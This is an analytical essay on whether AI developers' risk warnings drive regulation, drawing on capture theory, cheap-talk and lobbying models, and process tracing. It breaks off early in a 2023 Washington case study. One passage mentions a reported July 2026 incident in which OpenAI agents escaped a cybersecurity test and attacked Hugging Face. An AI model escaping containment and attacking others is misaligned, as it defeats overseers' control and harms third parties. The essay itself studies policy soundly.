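# Do AI developers' risk warnings shape regulation, or do regulators act on their own assessments?

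## The dispute, who takes which side, and the terms it uses

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them warn governments that these models could cause serious harm, and ask for laws that would apply to their own products. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether the warnings shape regulation. Some think they do, perhaps to the companies' advantage. Others think officials would have written much the same rules based on their own assessments.

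AI developers often issue risk warnings around the time of major business moves. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation in the same week that his company released its most capable public model. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development on the day OpenAI filed confidentially to go public; Anthropic had filed a week earlier. The timing is consistent with both readings that The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* sets out. The charitable reading is that the firms believe the risks are real and want rules that bind their competitors too, and the uncharitable one is that policy papers are an easy way to protect their reputations.

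A risk warning is a developer's statement, public or private, that its own kind of product could cause serious harm. The influence account is the claim that such warnings changed whether a government made a rule, which risks the rule covers or what it requires. Agenda-setting is a weaker form of influence that determines which problems officials attend to, but not what they do about them. Regulatory capture is a stronger charge, that an industry's own actions have turned regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the industry acted, that the rule changed as a result, and that the change harmed the public. A warning that led a legislature to address a real danger would be influence without capture.

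### How warnings might steer the rules

Critics who say the warnings serve the companies propose several mechanisms, and the best known concerns competition. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark wrote in it that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). In the most widely repeated line, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic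 Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people would have to acknowledge before they could tame it.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei also rejected the charge and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. These responses don't really answer Sacks, because a company can agree with the White House on most things and still have influenced state legislatures. But his claim is causal, and it holds only if the state bills would have failed, or come out weaker, without Anthropic.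 He also has a stake in the dispute, because he invests in the kind of company he says the bills damage.

A columnist argues in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large firm can absorb easily and a start-up cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does. He considers it significant that Amodei asks for audits but leaves out liability. As a precedent, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the leading companies are building "a wall or a moat" and giving safety as their reason, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

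How much a rule would hinder competitors depends on whom it covers. A law that applies only to the largest developers costs a small start-up nothing until it grows into the law's scope. The Townhall columnist names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, because its openly released models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But he also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit the previous year, so it could easily afford an audit. A ban on releasing models openly would affect Meta more, but the case for that ban needs a separate argument.

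Other critics are less concerned with who can compete than with which harms get attention. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making in Europe, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. He argues that while the tobacco firms cast doubt on present harm, AI executives talk up future catastrophe, so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. He points out that official papers on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter on extinction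 that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had put out that May. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the same complaint to the Associated Press, citing military AI that already helps to kill people.

The borrowed wording is decent evidence of agenda-setting because it shows where von der Leyen's language came from, but it is poor evidence about what the Commission then decided. Generative AI also reached the public in late 2022, between the older documents and the speech, so officials had the new technology to worry about as well as the letter. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

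The advertising version is simpler and holds that warnings promote the product, since a system that could end civilisation can presumably handle a firm's invoices. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger wrote in *AI Could Be Dangerous* that alarm convinces investors they cannot afford to miss the boom. Michael Burry, the investor known for foreseeing the 2008 housing collapse, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery", a remark that Goble (2026) took as her starting point in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*. This version has the least to do with regulation. If the warnings are aimed at the stock market, they can succeed without any legislation, and any law that follows is a side effect.

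The last mechanism concerns who oversees AI developers. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps a company avoid a law and action that changes the law itself. They place AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, in the second group. A developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches some level of capability. The developer defines the levels and usually runs the tests. Regulators come to treat the developer as the technical authority, and a voluntary framework replaces what might have been a legal duty. Yew and Judge call this backburning, after the practice of fighting a wildfire with a controlled fire.

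They acknowledge that the techniques may well protect people. They also write about techniques rather than warnings, so the connection has to be inferred: a warning creates a demand for tests, and the developers are well placed to supply them. But their quotations complicate Kayser-Bril's history. Amodei argued in 2024 that the young science of evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 to focus on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices. That is quite close to asking for more research, the tobacco industry's strategy that Kayser-Bril thinks the AI companies abandoned.

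Conrad Stosz used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency that tests AI models. He told the Associated Press that the companies are not asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it, and are instead promising to write their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. Stosz now works for an evaluation company, which gives him an interest in how such arrangements turn out. After Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November 2026, a conservative commentator went further in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and alleged that Anthropic's circle controls the bodies that would do the auditing. But by the commentator's own summary, Amodei wants mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and wants government to be able to block a release. Licensed evaluators may still have awkward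 ties to the companies they inspect, but that is a different problem from companies choosing their own evaluators.

These mechanisms do not all predict the same law. A moat requires binding rules that are expensive to follow, while self-made oversight depends on the state holding back. Diversion could end in a law on catastrophic risk that ignores discrimination, or in no law at all, and advertising requires no law. A critic who is free to switch between these mechanisms can explain any outcome, which is a reason to choose one before looking at a case.

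### What officials might know for themselves

The own-assessment account holds that, without developers' warnings, officials would have acted much as they did, on evidence they gathered or judged themselves. CAISI tests models from several of the large developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. Officials can also turn to outside experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts from 37 countries, drawn from universities, industry, government and civil society, rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel thought 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, which the study defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts differed on their top three worries, with 26.8 per cent naming weapons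 and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent the centralisation of power, and 22.1 per cent disinformation. This study alone would give an official grounds to regulate both the future dangers that developers stress and the present ones that AlgorithmWatch thinks they hide.

Regulators' own assessments may not be fully independent of developers. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for policymakers. Government testers often depend on what a company agrees to show them. Information capture is the control an industry gains over a regulator by supplying most of the technical information the regulator relies on. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, suspects something similar. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* took the testing agreements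 that the US government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 as a sign that industry expertise was leading the government. But such agreements could equally help a government make its own assessment. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what the testers found and whether anyone acted on it.

Officials can also reject the warnings. The Associated Press reported that President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. That position is independent of the developers in a sense, but it is hardly a technical assessment.

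Developers' warnings and regulation may also have a common cause, meaning an event or a new capability that produces both. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports, citing an outside investigation, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. By 11 September, when the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) appeared, Anthropic staff were publicly discussing human extinction and policymakers in Washington and Sacramento were working on new guardrails. Both could be responses to the attack, without one having caused the other. The warnings could still have influenced regulation if they shaped how lawmakers interpreted the attack.

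### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the most direct answer to the critics in October 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called the advertising, diversion and capture stories all "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would make a very stupid corporate plot.

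For the outside experts' views, he relies on a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which analysed answers from 1,580 AI researchers. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024 the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Across three wordings of the question, the average answer was 18.2 per cent, and 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more.

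With a response rate that low, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for participation bias in the survey's 2023 wave, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Answers also varied widely, with a quarter of respondents in the later survey putting the chance at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded from this spread that the field has no consensus to defer to. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to the percentages altogether because no data support them. Her objection bears on whether the fear is justified, but doesn't affect Alexander's point that people without shares in Anthropic have it too.

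Alexander says that outsiders are *just as* concerned as company staff, but the survey cannot support that comparison, because its organisers think it probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies. The survey does show that worry is common well beyond those companies. Alexander's individual cases also support his argument less than he suggests. He counts Geoffrey Hinton among the unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger.

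The argument from history is stronger. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would coordinate with an international body. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Clark's interest in new forms of oversight also predates Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a market in regulation when Clark was at OpenAI. A critic could fairly reply that Clark has long favoured private regulators.

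These men's long-held beliefs explain why they worry better than they explain why their warnings become stronger or weaker over time. Altman said in late 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and by June 2026 he wanted a body that could slow the whole field down. The change might be due to more capable models, a share offering, or an approaching election.

The warnings have hurt the companies, which supports the argument that they would make a stupid plot. The White House publicly attacked Anthropic over them, and Kinzinger blames two years of frightening talk for much of the opposition to data centres. The richest technology firms have not joined in either. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told Trump that he agreed there had been too much alarm. But Nvidia sells to every developer and would gain little from shielding two of them from competition. Companies also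 sometimes adopt bad strategies, so a poor plot is unlikely but not impossible.

If Alexander is right about the warners' sincerity, the influence account is still mostly untouched, because a sincere warning can change a law as easily as a cynical one. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo believes in the danger, but he also thinks the companies' warnings are having a bad effect. He told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. From the opposite camp, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accuses the warners of seeking permanent control over AI but concedes that most of them mean what they say. Goble sensibly concludes that a real danger and a commercial advantage can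 exist together, and asks who could afford to comply with the proposed rules.

A developer's motive matters to an official deciding how far to trust its warning, but finding out whether the warning altered a rule requires looking at what officials read, whom they met and what they changed.

### Lobbying in the other direction

Developers and their allies also put considerable effort into blocking regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies, much of the industry fought it, and the AI Now Institute contrasted this with the industry's earlier willingness to be regulated. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that IBM had about ten full-time lobbyists working on AI and Meta had about thirty lobbyists, and that both companies resisted regulation. Yew and Judge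 point out that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that the final text contains an exemption. Industry influence of this kind aims for less regulation and doesn't depend on warnings of catastrophe, which might make the lobbyists' job harder if the public took them seriously.

In mid-2026, two members of the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, presented a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and give CAISI more money, according to Leicht, in *The Flood*. In return, it would grant the industry's long-standing request for preemption, meaning that the federal law would override many state AI laws. A developer that had both warned of catastrophe and lobbied against state regulation could find both of its requests in this draft.

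## How the causes of a rule can be told apart

A bill may contain what a developer asked for because the developer influenced it, but the request and the bill may also have a common cause. Suppose a new model turns out to be able to write working attack code, and both the company's staff and a government laboratory notice in March. The company's chief executive gives a speech about it in April, and a minister announces a bill in May. The bill follows the speech and covers what it described, but the ministry could have written the bill without anyone there having heard the speech.

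The order of events can also mislead because companies and regulators anticipate each other. A company that expects a bill in the autumn has reason to call for regulation in the summer, while it may still influence the drafting. The expected bill then caused the warning, even though the warning came first. Officials also anticipate companies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions models in which regulators want to serve the public but hold back because they fear political or legal retaliation from the industry. A company that regulators fear in this way affects the rule without making any statement that a historian could date.

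The choice of cases can also mislead. Suppose a government has 100 occasions on which it might regulate AI, and a prominent warning comes before 80 of them. It makes a rule on 8 of those 80 occasions and on 2 of the other 20. Someone who collects only the rules will find that warnings preceded eight of the ten, and may well take this as evidence that warnings lead to rules. But the government makes rules at the same rate, one time in ten, with or without a warning. To notice this, a researcher also needs the warnings that no rule followed and the rules that no warning preceded, which are harder to find because they attract less comment.

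### When warnings ought to work

Theories of regulation help narrow down when a company's warning should make a difference. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) applies this view to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. The reasoning draws on Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while millions of consumers each lose a little and have no reason to organise. Engstrom (2013) describes regulatory capture in this classic account as a structural problem that lets some interests win systematically.

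If Stigler was right, a company's warnings about risk hardly matter, because its influence comes from money and organisation and the warnings are at most a cover. His account also suggests that companies will have the most influence over details the public isn't watching, such as definitions and exemptions. But it fits an industry whose members agree on what they want, and AI companies don't. Carpenter and Moss think that firms can unite more easily behind deregulation, which saves all of them money, than behind a barrier to entry, which hurts some of them.

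Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from a costly rule if its competitors' costs rise by more than its own, since the competitors then raise prices or sell less. More exactly, the firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half at a company with $10 million. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI describe this advantage as a moat.

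Bruce Yandle, an American economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a political side to this in 1983 with his story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking that day was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave legislators a public reason for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet. The bootleggers' support doesn't show that they influenced the outcome, because the Baptists may have been numerous enough to win without them. The form of a rule can also be a clue to its causes, since the bootleggers needed a ban on selling, and an enforced ban on drinking would have ruined them. The story is harder to apply to AI developers because the same company can both supply the public reason for a rule and profit from it.

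Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the sheer volume of technical material they submit. An official with six weeks to read several thousand pages may end up relying on whoever wrote them. Developers' warnings should therefore have the most influence on subjects where the government has no tests or specialists of its own. However, Tai (2019) argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies pay to produce information the public needs partly because they expect to benefit from influencing the rule, so regulators who insulate themselves from that influence also lose some of the information.

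All of these theories assume that the company has to change the official's position. Hall and Deardorff, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting and political advice that the legislators lack the staff to produce. Such cases don't fit fully into either the influence account or the own-assessment account. The legislator formed the opinion independently of the company, but the bill may exist only because the company helped, if the legislator would otherwise have run out of time.

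### Advice from a biased expert

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser who wants a different decision. Applied to regulation, the simplest version of their model has an expert who knows the size of a risk and an official who doesn't. The risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants a response equal to the risk, such as 0.2 for a risk of 0.2, and the expert wants one that is higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted. The official knows *b*, nobody can verify what the expert says, and the expert's message affects each side's loss only through the official's response.

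Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the expert announces an exact figure. If the official believed it, an expert who saw a risk of 0.5 would announce 0.6 and get exactly the response he wanted. The official knows this and subtracts 0.1, so the expert adds another 0.1, and so on, which means the official can't rely on exact figures. A vague statement can still be credible when there are only two possible responses and they are far apart, because an expert who exaggerates may get a much stronger response than he wants.

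Let the expert say either "low" or "high", and call the dividing line *a*. When the official hears "low", she knows only that the risk lies between 0 and *a*, so she chooses the midpoint, *a*/2. When she hears "high", she chooses (1 + *a*)/2. For her to be able to believe both messages, an expert who sees a risk of exactly *a* must not care which one he sends. The response he wants, *a* + *b*, then has to lie halfway between her two responses:

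*a* + *b* = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and the responses are 0.15 and 0.65. An expert who sees 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 from each response. An expert who sees 0.2 would like 0.3. Saying "low" gets him a response 0.15 too low, and saying "high" gets him one 0.35 too high, so he tells the truth.

Finer distinctions are impossible at this level of bias. Each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so three intervals would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), derives a general condition which implies that three messages need a bias below 1/12 and two need a bias below 1/4. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the dividing line has moved down to 0, so the expert says "high" whatever he has seen and the warning carries no information.

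Even two crude messages help the official considerably. Without advice she would always choose 0.5, and her average squared error would be 0.083. With the two messages it falls to 0.031. Hearing "high" influences her, since it moves her response from 0.5 to 0.65. But the expert doesn't make regulation stricter overall. He says "low" 30 per cent of the time and "high" 70 per cent, and the average response is still 0.5. His bias only makes the advice less precise. He could push the average up only if the official underestimated his bias, so a dispute about developers' motives does have some bearing on policy.

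The direction of the expert's bias also matters. With a bias of +0.1, reassurance is fairly precise and alarm is vague, because "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If the expert instead wants a response 0.1 weaker than the official would choose, the dividing line moves to 0.7, so "high" covers only 0.7 to 1. Warnings from a company that would rather be left alone are therefore more informative. Critics who suspect developers of using regulation to keep out competitors are in effect assuming a positive bias, while the industry's record of lobbying against bills suggests a negative one. A company could have both if it wants stricter testing and weaker liability, which a model with one scale can't represent.

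The model always allows an outcome in which the official ignores the expert and the expert, knowing this, says anything at all, so the figures above are the most that a warning could convey. It also leaves out that real developers don't know the true risk and that warnings can hurt the developers who give them, as Anthropic found when the White House attacked it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places Crawford and Sobel's model, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range. At the other end are models in which the expert may withhold information but can't lie. A developer's speech about catastrophe is close to the first kind, and a test result that the government can reproduce is close to the second.

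### When the regulator can test for itself

Government evaluation institutes such as CAISI might make companies more honest, and Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, gives a reason why. In his game, a politician wants to know whether voters favour a change, and a lobbyist who knows the answer wants the change regardless. Lobbying costs the lobbyist something, and the politician can pay to check the claim. The same reasoning applies if the question is whether a product is dangerous and the lobbyist is a company that wants a rule either way.

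The company would always warn if the official believed every warning. If she checked them all, it would warn only when the warning was true, and checking would be a waste of money. So each side has to be somewhat unpredictable. Suppose the official starts out 60 per cent sure that the product is safe, and the loss from a wrong decision is 1. By Rasmusen's formula, the company bluffs in one out of six cases in which the product is safe if a check costs 0.2, and in four out of nine if it costs 0.4. How often the official checks depends instead on what the warning costs the company compared with what the rule is worth to it. If the warning costs a quarter of what the rule is worth, she checks three warnings in four. The chance that the product is safe and she imposes a rule anyway is then 2.5 per cent with the cheaper check and 6.7 per cent with the more expensive one.

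In Rasmusen's game, the politician never investigates unless somebody has lobbied her. Rasmusen concluded that voters gain from lobbying when she would otherwise have decided in ignorance, but not when she would otherwise have investigated on her own. In a comment on the article, Sloof (1997) found that Rasmusen had overlooked a plausible outcome of the game, and that lobbying doesn't always fully replace independent investigation.

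Suppose a developer's warning leads an official to order a test, and she bases a rule on the results. The warning prompted her to examine the risk, but her own assessment determined the rule's content, so each account explains part of the case. Austen-Smith (1992), in *Information and Influence*, modeled a similar division in a legislature, where an interest group can lobby once when a committee decides what to propose and again when the members vote.

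Rasmusen's official decides whether to check after she has heard the claim. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the official already has a reading of her own and the expert knows she has one, and found that this can make the expert *less* informative. Exaggeration becomes less risky, because the official's own evidence will pull her response back towards the truth. The expert also dislikes being unable to predict her response exactly, which works in the other direction, but this effect is weaker. With a bias of 0.05, an expert facing an uninformed official can send three credible messages, with dividing lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. If the official has a reading whose typical error is 0.3, the lines move to about 0.09 and 0.39, so the top message covers a wider range and is less informative. Once the typical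 error falls below about 0.09, the expert conveys nothing.

Having a test of her own can even leave the official worse off. In another of Moreno de Barreda's examples, the risk is 0, ½ or 1 and the expert's bias is ⅓. Without a test, the expert truthfully reports the lowest risk but doesn't distinguish between the other two, and the official's average loss is 1/24, or about 0.042. If she has a test that is right 70 per cent of the time, the expert reveals nothing and her average loss rises to 6/85, or about 0.071. This result is for particular numbers, and a sufficiently accurate test would leave her better off. Moreno de Barreda also cites earlier work by Olszewski in which the expert wants a reputation for honesty and the official's ability to cross-check makes him more truthful. Developers who expect to deal with the same institute for years may be closer to that case.

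An official who has a good test therefore learns less from a warning, but the warning and the rule can still coincide, since both may follow the actual risk. If an institute's tests are accurate and independent, the most natural explanation when they coincide is that the risk led to both. If the institute sees only what a company chooses to show it, the test and the warning come from the same source, and comparing them is a weaker check than the official thinks.

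### What it takes to prove capture

Capture is harder to prove than influence. According to Carpenter and Moss, anyone who alleges it must define the public interest specifically enough for someone else to refute the definition. The critic must also show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

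Critics who allege capture often don't say what the public interest is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking for it in laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and treating a departure from them in the industry's favour as a sign of capture. This is practical for an old agency with a clear statute, but it works less well for frontier AI, where the disputed rule is often the first law on its subject and has no earlier one to depart from. A critic then has to argue directly about what the public needs, and people who worry about extinction will answer differently from people who worry about discrimination.

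Evidence of intent has to show more than a motive. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual allegation of regulatory capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrel with his son a few days before. The quarrel makes the son a suspect but would not be enough to convict him. Their best historical example is a letter from 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator of railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's wish for supervision while coming to share the railroads' view. The letter records one interested lawyer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission did, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

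The fact that an industry benefits from a rule does not prove that the industry caused it. Stigler thought that one should deduce a law's intended effects from its actual effects, and later economists followed him. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, for instance, found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more heavily, and called this predation. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In the cotton industry, large firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many veto points in American politics or public support would also explain why the rule stayed as it was.

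They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that the Townhall columnist used as a precedent for AI audits, comes closest to meeting the standard. Even in that case, they think proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy remains hard to find.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard, which requires proof of intent, will let some real capture go undiagnosed, because companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public and much lobbying is private. They defend the standard by arguing that people currently diagnose capture far too often. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better served by abolishing the rule or starting again.

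Capture can also mean less regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most plausible cases of capture in recent decades have been of this kind. One of their examples is preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. In AI, a critic who looks only for rules that keep out competitors could miss a company that used its reputation for responsibility to get a weaker law, though that charge would have to meet the same standard of proof.

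### Process tracing

Political scientists and historians use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case. The researcher lists the steps the claim implies, works out what evidence each would leave, and looks for it. If a warning changed a rule, an official must have received it and taken it seriously, somebody must have altered a draft, and the change must have survived into the final rule. Those steps could leave meeting records, emails and successive versions of the text. If officials acted on their own assessment, there may be tests they commissioned before the warning, or a draft that predates it.

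Evidence supports one account more strongly the more likely it is under that account relative to the other. If *p* is the starting probability of the influence account, *x* is the chance of finding the evidence if that account is true, and *y* is the chance of finding it if officials acted on their own assessment, then Bayes' rule gives the influence account a new probability of *px* / [*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*]. The accounts must be defined so that only one can be true, for instance by asking whether a particular clause would have been in the law without the warning.

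In an invented example, a company's warnings are as likely as not to have influenced a clause in a rule. A warning coming before the rule is almost certain if the company was influential (0.95), but developers warn so often that it is also likely if the company wasn't (0.70). Knowing that the warning came first therefore raises the probability of influence only from 0.50 to 0.58. A researcher might instead find an internal memo in which the ministry justifies the clause with the company's claims. Such a memo might turn up 40 per cent of the time if the company was influential and 10 per cent of the time if it wasn't, so the memo alone would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.80.

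| Evidence (invented) | Chance under influence | Chance under own assessment | Probability of influence, from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning came first | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| A memo rests on a firm's claims | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| A full search finds no such memo | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The combined figure assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know which account is true. Two newspaper articles based on the same leak are not independent and should count as one piece of evidence. The last row shows that failing to find a memo is also evidence, though weaker, because most influence leaves no memo. If the researcher could not see the files, for example because the government released none, the absence of a memo means very little.

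Timing is better evidence against a warning's influence than for it. If officials finished a draft containing the clause before the warning was made, and they hadn't heard the warning privately, then it didn't cause the clause. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to survive but gains little support by passing. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as a distinctive error in a company's submission that reappears in the law.

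The result depends on the invented numbers, which are matters of judgement. Someone who began by giving influence a probability of only 0.20 would reach 0.50 after reading the memo. Hall and Deardorff's theory would also make the memo weaker evidence of influence, because an official who had already decided on the clause might still borrow a company's figures as a convenient way to justify it. If that raises the chance of such a memo under own assessment from 0.10 to 0.30, the memo raises the probability of influence from 0.50 to only 0.57. A researcher would then want to know when the official made up her mind, which a diary or an earlier speech might show better than the memo.

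### Questions to ask of each case

Applied to AI regulation, these ideas lead to five questions.

1. **What did officials know beforehand?** Their own tests, expert reports, earlier drafts and incidents that they could see for themselves all favour own assessment, so long as they didn't get the information from the developers in the first place.
2. **Who warned, and whom did they tell?** A private briefing to the person drafting a rule is more likely to have mattered than an interview. If academics or opponents of the industry gave the same warning, the developers' version may have added nothing. Several developers with similar interests aren't several independent witnesses, either. Moreno de Barreda cites a result by Krishna and Morgan that, when two experts lean the same way, an official who consults them in turn can't do better than to ignore the more biased one.
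3. **What did the firms ask for?** A company that calls for "safety testing" and gets it has shown little, since nearly everybody asks for that. An unusual threshold or exemption that only one company requested is much better evidence. It also matters what the company opposed, and whether it lost.
4. **What does the rule say?** Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), separate the content of a policy from its enforcement and from the institutions that carry it out. A strict text with no budget for inspectors may suit a company better than a mild one with many.
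5. **What did the warning change?** It may have drawn officials' attention to AI at all, or affected which risks they chose to cover, or altered what the rule requires. A minister who repeats a developer's phrase is evidence of the first and perhaps the second. Evidence of the third has to come from the text, ideally from two drafts with the warning in between.

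## Washington and London in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic discussed the risks of AI with senior officials at the White House and, twenty days later, at 10 Downing Street. By November the American government had ordered developers of the largest models to report on them, while the British government had set up a team to test models and decided not to legislate yet. Both governments heard the warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain why their responses differed. The warnings might explain why both governments became much more interested in catastrophic risk that year and why each founded an evaluation institute. But officials in both capitals could also try the technology themselves, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

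### Washington before the warnings

Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, led the Biden White House's work on AI. Early in 2021 he gave Tim Wu, the White House's adviser on competition, a card headed "TECH POLICY". AI was already on it, as the last item. Wu recalled this in *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed published in the week of the executive order.

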